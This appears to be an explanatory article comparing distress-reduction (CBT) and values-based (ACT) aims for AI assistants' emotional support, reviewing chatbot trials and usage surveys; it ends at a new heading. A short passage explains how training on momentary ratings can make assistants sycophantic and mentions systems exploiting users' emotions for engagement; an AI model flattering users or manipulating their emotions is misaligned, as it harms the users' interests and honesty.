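# Should AI assistants try to change users' emotions or help them act on their values?

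## The two aims and how they differ

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People mostly use them to find information or get work done, but some also write to them about grief, dread, loneliness and family quarrels. A reply can aim to make the person feel better or to help them do what matters to them. Psychotherapists have long disagreed over a similar choice. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats distress by changing thoughts and behaviour, and its researchers usually look for a fall in symptoms. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a form of CBT, aims to help people act on their values rather than to remove painful feelings. Companies that build AI assistants face the choice in a new setting, because each trains one system to answer millions of people and seldom learns what they did next.

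### One message and three replies

A woman writes to an assistant that her brother is getting married on Saturday. They have not spoken since their father's funeral, and she feels sick about going to the wedding. She wants the assistant to tell her it is fine to stay away.

The assistant could reply with approval and comfort: "Of course it's fine to stay home. You don't owe anyone a day that makes you ill, and you've carried enough since your dad died. Be gentle with yourself tonight and try to sleep."

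Another uses a CBT technique to lower her anxiety: "Feeling sick makes sense if you're expecting something awful. What exactly do you picture happening on Saturday? You could write it down with a number for how likely it is, then add two other ways the day could go and see whether the sick feeling shifts." The technique turns a vague dread into a specific prediction that she can weigh against the alternatives.

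A reply meant to help her act on her values would leave the question of permission undecided: "I don't think I can settle that for you yet. What kind of sister do you want to be to your brother, now that your father is gone? If you want to reconnect with him, you could go to the ceremony and leave before dinner, or just send him a message tomorrow. If you need to keep your distance, we can work out how to tell him."

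Her values might favour staying away. Perhaps her brother humiliated her at the funeral and she has decided not to put up with that again, or she is fairly sure that her arrival would start a row and spoil his day. An assistant that encouraged her to go because reconciliation sounds admirable would be promoting somebody else's values. A therapist who cared only about her anxiety might well urge her to go, because avoiding a feared event often brings relief that evening but leaves the fear intact for the next christening or funeral.

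The two aims differ in what counts as a good reply, and either could be a reason to attend the wedding or stay home. Under the distress aim, a supportive reply is judged by how much it reduces painful feelings or symptoms. Under the values aim, it is judged by how much it helps people act on what matters to them, whether or not they feel better. "Values" here means lasting principles that people use to guide and judge their conduct. Hers could include loyalty to family and refusing to tolerate contempt. Attending the wedding is a goal, because she will have met or missed it by Saturday night. Her wish to hear that she may stay home is a passing want. Valued action is behaviour that serves her values, even when it is uncomfortable.

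The two aims often lead to the same reply. A student who panics the night before an exam he cares about needs to calm down to do what matters to him, so helping him calm down serves both aims. The wedding message is harder because she could get relief right away, but might lose something that matters to her as a result.

An aim is also different from a technique, since the same technique can serve either aim. The assistant could teach the woman a breathing exercise to lower her anxiety so that she can sleep, or to help her stay in her seat through the vows while still feeling ill. Planning a step towards her brother can serve the values aim, but it can also be a way to improve her mood. Therapists who use behavioural activation, a CBT method, have depressed patients schedule activities that matter to them in order to lift the depression. A single transcript may therefore not reveal which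 aim an assistant serves. Clearer evidence comes from cases where the technique achieves one aim but not the other, such as when she calms down but stays home against her own better judgement, or when she goes, shakes all afternoon and is glad she went.

### Three outcomes and the usual scales

Arguments about emotional support often treat three outcomes as one: feeling better within the conversation, having fewer symptoms over the following weeks, and acting on one's values. The soothing reply would probably give the woman the most relief at one in the morning. But how anxious she is a month later depends partly on what she does on Saturday and how her family takes it. Whether she has acted on her values depends on what they are, which she may not know until she has thought about it.

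A defender of the distress aim can care about either of the first two outcomes. If the goal is to reduce symptoms over weeks, the distress aim may itself be a reason to reject the soothing reply.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that an AI can appeal to users in the moment without benefiting them in the longer term. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk for five to ten minutes every weekday, over four weeks, with versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, such as by simulating emotion and self-disclosure. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions tuned to avoid relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap was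 4 points. Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The participants were a cross-section of the public, so the trial is weaker evidence about people who start out in serious distress and have more room to improve.

To measure outcomes over weeks, researchers mostly use short self-report questionnaires. Three of these appear often in research on both therapy and chatbots.

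| Scale | What it measures | Range | Better scores are | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | 0–27 | Lower | 10 or more: probable major depression |
| GAD-7 | Symptoms of anxiety | 0–21 | Lower | 10 or more: probable generalised anxiety disorder |
| WHO-5 | Wellbeing | 0–100 | Higher | Below 50: poor wellbeing |

The ranges and thresholds come from *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9* (Arrona-Gómez, Godino-Cruz and colleagues, 2026). The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions and the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) has seven. On both, respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has five positive statements, each scored from 0 to 5, and researchers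 multiply the total by four to convert it to the 100-point scale.

On the PHQ-9, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depressive symptoms, and a change of 5 points is a suggested minimum for clinical relevance, according to *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*. These benchmarks help readers judge the size of the effects reported in trials. The threshold of 10 is a screen and cannot replace a diagnosis. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that compared this threshold with semi-structured psychiatric interviews. The threshold correctly identified 88% of those with a current major depressive episode and correctly ruled out 86% of those without one.

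These scales would barely register the woman's distress that night. If three of the seven GAD-7 symptoms have bothered her on several days in the past two weeks, she scores 3 out of 21, well under the threshold, however sick she feels as she types. The scales suit lasting conditions, and many people who write to an assistant at night are having a bad week rather than suffering from a disorder.

None of the three assesses valued action either. The WHO-5 comes closest. Its statements, listed in *Impact of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic on Psychological Well-Being*, are mainly about feeling cheerful, calm, active and rested, but the last is that daily life "has been filled with things that interest me". Wellbeing in this sense is more than the absence of symptoms. Among the 3,364 Armenian and Georgian doctors and nurses whom Arrona-Gómez and colleagues studied, depression and anxiety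 scores were closely correlated (0.75 to 0.78), but their correlations with wellbeing were weaker (−0.51 to −0.59). Squaring the wellbeing correlations implies that either symptom score accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in wellbeing. Even so, a person can be interested, rested and cheerful while neglecting what she cares about most, and someone who is caring for a dying parent as she believes she should may score badly for months.

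### Why an assistant has an aim that nobody chose

An assistant can have an aim in these matters even if its developer never gave it one, because training rewards some replies over others, and whatever the rewarded replies have in common works as an aim. Developers first train a model to predict text and then refine it in a stage called post-training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). In one common method, people read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Since nobody can rate every reply, developers use these ratings to train a preference model, a separate model that predicts which reply people will prefer. It gives each reply a score, r. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%.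 The developer then adjusts the assistant until its replies tend to earn higher scores.

Suppose most raters who see the wedding message prefer the soothing reply. Soothing replies then score higher, so training makes them more likely, both for this woman and for anyone who writes in a similar mood. This happens without anyone at the company deciding that relief tonight matters more than her brother. If the raters had preferred the reply about her values, training would have made replies like that more likely, again without anyone deciding that it should.

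Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models to win human approval in brief, isolated interactions, although people go on to use them for months. A rating given right after reading a reply can't reflect what the person did afterwards. Training on such ratings is one way models can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

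Developers can also write down a standard and train towards it. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic builds artificial scenarios in which people seek relationship advice. The company's assistant, Claude, writes two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well they fit the company's constitution, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave. Outsiders can at least dispute a written standard. It still has to favour some replies to the wedding message over others, and if the standard is only "be helpful and caring", the grader has to decide what counts as caring. An aim can also come from commercial pressure. In an earlier post on emotional uses of Claude, Anthropic warned of systems that, through their training or their makers' business incentives, exploit users' emotions to increase engagement (how much and how often people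 use a product) or revenue.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

Estimates of chatbot use for emotional support or companionship in 2026 range from under 3% to about a third, largely because researchers asked different groups different questions. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which gives the narrowest figure for American adults, 10% said in February that they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), based on the same survey of 5,119 people, puts use for emotional support at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over.

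The health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked a wider question in a poll that began the same month and got a higher figure. It found that 16% of US adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about mental health, a category that includes looking up symptoms. Only 9% had used it to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure. In Britain, 33% of participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial began, though only 8% did so weekly. Most had used general-purpose assistants, and 5% had used companion apps, which are sold as a friend or partner.

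Estimates for young people vary more widely. The Washington Times (2026) reported a RAND study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The study surveyed 1,009 people in November 2025, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026). In England, only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students reported using chatbots for mental health support, according to Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Differences in country and age probably explain part of the gap. Wording may explain more, because a fifteen-year-old who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not think of it as mental health support.

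*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who already used generative AI, found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Because the study covered only AI users, it is weak evidence about the whole population, but it suggests that people in distress, who have the most at stake in an assistant's choice of aim, are also the most likely to seek its support.

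Counts of conversations give much smaller numbers than counts of people. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* summarised an OpenAI study in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection. Anthropic found that users sought personal guidance of any kind in roughly 6% of conversations with Claude, and 12% of those were about relationships, or less than 1% of the total. If someone uses an assistant for work every day and writes about her brother once, that one conversation will barely affect the percentage.

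A 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post gives some indication of what people want from chatbots. Newsday reported that 27% of Americans bring them personal, emotional or social queries, a broad group that includes people looking for entertainment. Of that group, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on handling difficult situations with other people (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026).

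## The case for reducing distress

Suffering is bad for the person who suffers, and anyone who can relieve it with little effort or harm has a reason to do so. A man with a toothache does not have to show that a painkiller will help him live by his principles before he can have one. People who think assistants should reduce distress apply the same reasoning to dread, panic and despair. They can allow exceptions, perhaps for grief that fits a loss, but they think anyone who would leave the pain alone should explain why.

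Reducing distress also gives many people what they want from an AI assistant. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared the conversations of 766 people who had filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Those who scored 10 or more used ChatGPT more to seek support and to talk about loneliness and other people, and their use showed a marked late-night pattern. ChatGPT was no more likely to point them towards professional help than people who scored lower. But the answers about advice in the Elon University and Washington Post poll suggest that people want more than relief.

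People also need help between therapy appointments, according to Anat Shoshani, a professor at Reichman University in Israel and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes a support chatbot called Kai. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, she argues that therapists see people weekly, while panic comes at midnight or before an exam. Without a chatbot, many people would get no help. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, by Kuta, Novak and colleagues, cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones get minimally adequate treatment.

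Severe distress also makes it harder to choose and act. The PHQ-9 covers exhaustion, poor concentration and loss of interest, and the GAD-7 covers uncontrollable worry. Someone with several of these symptoms would struggle to answer a question like "What kind of sister do you want to be?" She may need to calm down before she can think about her brother. On this argument, relief comes first even for people who care more about helping users act on their values, because it restores users' capacity to do so.

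A developer can also test whether an assistant reduces distress without deciding what a good life would be for its users. For example, it can give the assistant to half of a group of volunteers, have everyone fill in the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire before and after eight weeks, and compare the two halves to see whether the assistant made a difference.

That last point matters to people who distrust moral guidance from a machine. Families and religions differ over what a sister owes a brother who has hurt her. An assistant that tries only to relieve her dread doesn't have to take a side, whereas one with a mistaken view of family duty would repeat it in many conversations. This approach isn't completely neutral, because weighing an easier night against a harder few months is already a judgement about what matters to her. A defender can reply that almost everyone wants less panic and despair,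 whatever else they believe, so this judgement is much less contentious than one about loyalty or forgiveness.

The case is strongest when it concerns symptoms over weeks rather than comfort in the moment.

### How CBT reduces distress

CBT is a method for reducing distress. Its therapists help people correct biased thoughts and unhelpful behaviour, and expect their emotions to change as a result, as Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*. In the CBT model, a situation prompts a thought, the thought produces a feeling, and the feeling drives behaviour. Some chatbots teach a shorter version called ABC, for activating event, belief and consequences. In both versions, much of the distress comes from how the person interprets the event.

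In the wedding example, the situation might be a message from an aunt about the seating plan. The woman thinks, "He'll ignore me in front of everyone and I'll fall apart." She feels nauseous and rates her dread at 90 out of 100. She drafts a text saying she has flu. Sending it would bring relief within minutes, but she would never learn whether her brother would have ignored her, and she would have one more experience of feeling better by staying away.

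An assistant that follows the model can start with the thought. It asks how likely he is to ignore her, and she says 80%. It asks for the evidence. He has not called since the funeral, but he did send an invitation, and he asked their aunt whether she was coming. She lowers her estimate to 40%. The assistant also asks how bad it would be if he did ignore her, because dread depends on how much harm she expects as well as how likely it is. She could sit with her aunt and leave after the ceremony. Her dread drops to 60.

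CBT can also start with behaviour. She could text her brother, "I'd like to come on Saturday. Is that all right with you?" Therapists call this a behavioural experiment, because his answer tests her prediction, which reassurance cannot do. If he replies coldly, her thought was accurate, and a competent therapist would stop questioning it and help her plan what to do, because CBT aims for accurate thoughts even when they are not comforting.

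The soothing reply would lower her dread but would not change the prediction. When the aim is to reduce distress, the CBT exchange succeeds if her anxiety falls and stays down, whether or not she goes to the wedding.

### The Kai trial

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested whether a chatbot can produce this kind of lasting fall in distress. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. Kai works inside messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It combines open conversation with daily check-ins, breathing exercises and guided reflection, and it draws on earlier conversations. The therapy groups had about 20 students each and met with a licensed psychologist for 90 minutes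 a week.

After 12 weeks, Kai had reduced GAD-7 anxiety scores by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. It reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 1.99 points more than the waiting list, but did not differ clearly from group therapy. Wellbeing scores on the WHO-5 rose by 5.72 points more with Kai than with group therapy and 9.16 points more than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not differ between the groups. Three months later, the difference in anxiety was still 1.65 points compared with group therapy and 2.08 points compared with the waiting list, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

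A gap of two points could mean that Kai users improved by two points, or that they stayed the same while everyone else got worse. The means for each group are in a companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). It covers 977 students and cites a registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), which gives an enrolment of 995, so the data almost certainly come from the same trial.

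| Mean score, start → 12 weeks | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | 54.86 → 61.40 | 52.39 → 53.10 | 52.95 → 50.39 |

Kai users' anxiety fell by about 0.9 points, while anxiety in both other groups rose by about 1.2. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other groups getting worse, so saying that "Kai reduced anxiety by two points" would misrepresent what its users experienced. The result is still meaningful, because randomisation lets the waiting list stand for what would have happened to Kai users without Kai, and preventing a rise in anxiety is a benefit. The trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress, which may be why anxiety rose in the other groups.

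Kai beat a form of group therapy that did no better than a waiting list on anxiety, so the trial is weak evidence that a chatbot can outperform effective therapy. In group therapy, 91% of the students called the sessions helpful although their average anxiety rose, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of relief.

Other features of the trial lower confidence in the size of the effect. Students reported all the outcomes themselves, and they knew which treatment they were getting. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, so the later figures are less reliable than those at 12 weeks. Shoshani works for the company, and Reichman University's announcement, *Therapy at your fingertips*, describes the study as a collaboration with Kai.ai. As precautions, an assistant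 with no ties to the company ran the randomisation, and the data analysts did not know which group was which. The registry entry records no outside funding, but it dates from 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. It also lists substance use as a primary outcome, which the abstract of the main paper leaves out.

Staff also supported Kai's users. Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that the software flagged as high-risk and could contact the student, and a support team was available around the clock. The researchers excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic, or already in treatment. They reported no serious adverse events, and only 4 of 336 Kai users and 5 of 331 therapy participants had a temporary increase in distress. These safety results come from people with mostly mild symptoms using software backed by clinical staff.

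The trial also does not show which aim produced the benefit. Kai mixes CBT with ACT, mindfulness and exercises on gratitude and purpose, so a student's anxiety may have fallen because she corrected a thought or because she started doing something that mattered to her. The group therapy drew on the same mix without lowering anxiety. Constant availability and personal tailoring may therefore have mattered more than the therapeutic content, although the researchers did not test them separately. The trial does provide evidence that a product of this kind can reduce symptoms.

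Dolan (2026) also reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This counts in Kai's favor if they no longer needed therapy, but against it if the chatbot made an untreated problem easier to live with.

### Therabot and the pooled trials

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, had a larger effect in people with more serious problems. Heinz and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes it as the most rigorous so far. The 210 participants were US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited, and the researchers followed up with both groups at eight weeks.

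Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points, according to Psychiatric News (2025). Symptom scores were still lower in the Therabot group at eight weeks. On average, participants spent about six hours with the chatbot and sent it 260 messages. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for generalised anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. Those percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway, since the waiting list improved by more than two-fifths as much as the Therabot group on the PHQ-9.

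Clinicians monitored Therabot's replies (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*), so this trial too tested software under supervision. Since the comparison group received nothing, some of the benefit may have come from expecting to improve or from simply having a regular activity.

Researchers who pool many trials find smaller and less certain effects. They usually report a standardised difference, the gap between the groups divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a meta-analysis of ten trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants. They found a standardised difference of 0.40 in favour of the chatbots for depression, but almost zero (0.03) for anxiety. In the Kai trial, where PHQ-9 depression scores had a standard deviation of about 5, a difference of 0.40 would be about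 2 points.

These averages mostly describe older software. Eight of the ten chatbots selected prewritten replies, and only two generated new text as today's assistants do. Neither Kai nor Therabot is among the ten. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their search in August 2026, they found no further trials that met their criteria. There are still too few trials of chatbots that use large language models, and the trials differ too much, to calculate a reliable average.

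Other recent reviews are no more precise. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials and gives a benefit of 0.46 for depression, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 1.02 to a harm of 0.10. The predicted range for a new trial in a similar setting is wider, from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. In *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, a review of 15 trials, the effect on depression was small to moderate. The effect on generalised anxiety was not significant after adjustment for publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often.

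Some trials found no advantage to using AI. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested a chatbot called Wysa with patients waiting for therapy in London's public health service. The average change in depression was 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, although only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, anxiety fell among young adults who received CBT from an AI, but not significantly more than among those who received nothing.

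The evidence is therefore better for depression than for anxiety, and better for the first two months than for later. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, found the greatest benefit at about eight weeks and no substantial effect at three months. In the Kai trial, by contrast, the clearest symptom benefit was for anxiety, and the difference lasted. This could be because Kai is a better product or because the trial's conditions were unusual.

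### Whether the results carry over to general assistants

Critics can object that Kai and Therabot provide little evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. Specialists designed Kai and Therabot for people in distress, and clinicians monitored both products, whereas a general assistant may go from fixing a spreadsheet to discussing a funeral within a minute.

Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 English-speaking adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT, or no intervention for three weeks. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, in which people look for small steps that would improve their situation. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no intervention, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT.

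The similarity is encouraging for general assistants, but it does not show that the two chatbots work equally well. The estimated difference was 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. Only 92 people completed the final survey. Neither chatbot produced a significant change in anxiety or wellbeing.

There was also no significant change on a scale that measures the severity of depression and how much it interferes with daily life. If relief restores the capacity to act, people whose symptoms ease should also begin to manage better at work and at home. The trial was small and three weeks may be too short to see this improvement, but so far the argument rests more on plausibility than on evidence from chatbots.

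The instructions also matter, because the ChatGPT group used it as a therapist on a schedule, which few people do on their own. The much larger trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, although many of its participants had little distress to relieve. A general assistant can probably reduce depressive symptoms in some people who use it deliberately for that purpose, but nobody has shown that it does so in ordinary use.

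General assistants seem able to make people feel supported in the moment. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked 431 people to read about an episode of verbal harassment and then rate replies from GPT-4o, laypeople and mental health professionals. Readers felt more heard and more confident that they could cope after the GPT-4o replies. The researchers also compared the advice in 3,652 replies from people and four models. About 65% of the models' suggestions involved addressing the problem, for instance by setting boundaries or seeking support, compared with 44% of the professionals' and 26% of the laypeople's. So an assistant can comfort people without encouraging avoidance. But the participants were only imagining the harassment, and the researchers measured their reactions immediately after they read the replies.

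### Whether a small average change matters

The other objection is that a couple of points on a questionnaire may make no difference to anyone's life. Kuta and colleagues put the smallest change that matters to patients at about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7. The average benefits of Kai, ChatMind and ChatGPT are all smaller than this. Therabot's 3.5-point advantage on the PHQ-9 is just above the threshold, but below the 5-point standard that some researchers use.

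A defender can answer that these thresholds describe change in one person, while a trial's average combines people who changed a lot with people who did not change. An average improvement of 2 points could mean that everyone improved by 2, or that a quarter of users improved by 8 and the rest stayed the same. Many students in the Kai trial started with low scores and could not have improved much, which lowers the average. Kai's effect on anxiety, compared with the waiting list, also varied from 1.14 points among the least lonely students to 2.92 among the loneliest.

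Whether a small improvement is worthwhile also depends on the time and money it takes. A patient who pays for an hour of therapy each week can reasonably expect to improve by more than two points. A two-point improvement may be enough for software that costs little and reaches people who would otherwise get nothing, provided it does not keep them from better help.

To see who improved substantially, researchers can count the people who start above the clinical threshold and finish below it. In their companion paper, Shoshani and colleagues found that 52 of the 92 Kai users who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more ended below 10, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 on the waiting list. This result looks far more impressive than a two-point average, but a student who went from 10 to 9 counts as much as one who went from 18 to 3.

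The waiting-list figure is also strangely low. People who score high on one occasion tend to score lower on the next, partly by chance, so some should drop below the threshold without any help. On the PTSD scale, 25 of the 46 waiting-list students who started above the threshold dropped below it. National stress might explain why so few recovered from anxiety, but it is hard to see why it would not also have kept their trauma scores high. Until researchers with no connection to Kai.ai repeat the trial, the proportion of users who recovered is a weaker basis for aiming to reduce distress than the modest average change.

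## The case for helping people act on their values

If the woman with the wedding invitation stays home, she may be no more anxious a month later than she was before it came, but she will have missed her brother's wedding. People who favour helping users act on their values think this loss counts, whatever her symptom scores are. They also think getting rid of a painful feeling often harms people more than the feeling would have.

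Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) offers the most developed version of this view. In *Psychological Flexibility as a Unified Model of Human Functioning*, Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012) describe pain as a natural consequence of living. They argue that people suffer unnecessarily when they respond to pain so rigidly that they can no longer adapt to their circumstances. ACT therapists ask clients to make room for a painful feeling only when it stands between them and something they want to do.

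### How avoidance narrows a life

Experiential avoidance means trying to escape unwanted thoughts and feelings even when doing so causes harm later. It works as a loop. The woman feels sick when she pictures the church, so she sends the flu text. The relief strengthens her habit of cancelling, because people tend to repeat whatever removes something unpleasant. A month later she cancels lunch with her aunt, who will ask about the wedding, and then mutes the family's group chat because every notification brings the feeling back. She now sees less of her family and has more to feel guilty about, which gives her more to avoid.

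CBT therapists would discourage the flu text too, but Hayes and colleagues apply the idea to feelings as well as events. People can leave a room if they dislike the rug, but they cannot leave their own memories, so they try to suppress them, drink, or avoid anything that might bring them back. These efforts often fail. In experiments, people told to suppress a thought later had it more often than people given no such instruction. Other efforts succeed but do serious harm, as when a survivor of abuse keeps the memories away by avoiding all intimate relationships. A man may take drugs to ease his grief after a death, but the drugs do not change the loss.

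An assistant can become another way to escape distress. If the woman gets reassurance at one in the morning whenever her dread rises, the relief makes her more likely to ask again, and she comes no closer to deciding about Saturday. Even the CBT exercise could become an escape if she decided to go only once her dread had dropped below 30 out of 100.

Hayes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which experiential avoidance accounted for 16–28% of the variation in behavioural health problems, equivalent to correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. The link is substantial, but it does not show that avoidance causes the problems, since people with worse problems also have more painful feelings to avoid. Hayes and colleagues also do not think avoidance is always harmful. It does damage when people use it everywhere, but an emergency nurse may need to keep her feelings at a distance during a shift. Similarly,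 someone waiting for a scan result due in the morning can't do anything about it tonight, so they lose nothing by asking an assistant for a quiz. An assistant that treated every request for comfort as avoidance would be misapplying the theory.

### The six processes of psychological flexibility

ACT is meant to build psychological flexibility, the ability to stay aware of the present and to persist or change course according to one's values. Hayes and colleagues divide it into six processes, grouped in pairs.

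The first pair, acceptance and defusion, concerns openness to thoughts and feelings. Acceptance means choosing to let a painful feeling be there without struggling against it. Someone who "accepts" her anxiety in the hope that it will go away is still trying to control it. Defusion means noticing a thought as a thought instead of treating it as a fact, for instance by saying "I'm having the thought that I'll fall apart." In one exercise, people repeat a painful word such as "loser" aloud for about 30 seconds, until it loses most of its meaning. A CBT therapist would ask whether a thought is accurate, whereas an ACT therapist tries to reduce its influence on behaviour whether or not it is accurate.

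The second pair concerns attention. Contact with the present moment is the ability to return attention to what is happening now after it has drifted into regret or prediction. Self-as-context means seeing oneself as the person who has thoughts and feelings, rather than as a fixed story such as "I'm the one who ruins family occasions."

The third pair is values and committed action. Values are the qualities people choose to bring to what they do, and committed action means building habits that express those qualities and returning to them after a lapse. The other processes serve these two. *The Six Core Processes of ACT*, from the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, the professional body for ACT, describes acceptance as a way to increase values-based action rather than an end in itself.

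Unlike a goal, a value can't be completed. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a man who values being a loving father. He acts on this value when he tells his children stories or comforts one who has skinned a knee, and if illness confines him to bed, he can find other ways to be loving. If he did these things only to avoid feeling guilty or disappointing someone, Hayes and colleagues would not call it valuing. The distinction between goals and values would help the woman if the trains stopped running on Saturday. She would miss her goal of attending the ceremony, but she could still act as a loyal sister by ringing her brother that evening.

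### Working through the wedding message

An assistant that followed this model would start by acknowledging that she feels sick and that the wedding comes soon after a death. When she writes that her brother will ignore her and she will fall apart, it would not dispute the prediction. It could answer that this may or may not happen, and ask what she tends to do when the thought takes over. She admits she has already drafted the flu text.

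The assistant could then ask whether letting the thought decide would take her towards the life she wants or away from it, a question that *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy in a Low-Income Country in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives as an example of what a therapist might ask. She says it would probably take her away, but that tonight she doesn't care. The assistant could suggest that she leave the text unsent until the morning.

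If she wants to go on, the assistant can ask about her values. ACT Mindfully's *ACT Made Simple* (2019) suggests questions such as how you want to treat yourself and others, and what you want people to remember about you at your funeral. Because she has just buried her father, the assistant could more gently ask what she hopes to be able to say in ten years about how she treated her brother this week. She says she wants to have turned up, because her mother would be heartbroken if she didn't. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science warns against values that people adopt out of social compliance, so the assistant asks whether she would still want to go if her mother never found out. She says yes, because her brother slept in a chair at the hospital every night of their father's last week so that she could go home.

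Now they can plan for her to sit near the aisle beside her aunt and leave before dinner. She expects to feel sick and decides in advance not to leave because of it. If the aim is to help her act on her values, the plan has worked even if she shakes through the vows and goes home exhausted.

The same questions could lead her to stay at home. Suppose her brother humiliated her in front of the mourners and has since told a cousin that she deserved it. When the assistant asks how she wants to treat herself, she says that she has put up with this for 20 years and wants to stop. The assistant has to consider whether her reason is self-respect or dread that she is describing as self-respect. It could ask her to imagine feeling perfectly calm about Saturday. If she would still stay away, her refusal is more likely to be valued action, but if she would go, dread was probably her reason for refusing.

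She says she would still stay away. In that case the flu text is the wrong message, because it hides her choice. She writes to her brother that she won't be coming, hopes the day goes well, and isn't ready to be in a room with him. She will probably feel guilty and sad on Saturday, so the assistant helps her plan to spend the afternoon with a friend who knows what happened.

The test is imperfect, because she can only guess what she would do if she were calm. She also asked for permission to stay away, so she may give whatever reason seems likely to get it. Two women could decline in the same words, one to escape a feeling and the other to keep a promise to herself, and an assistant could tell them apart only by the reasons they gave.

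### Enduring values and passing preferences in AI systems

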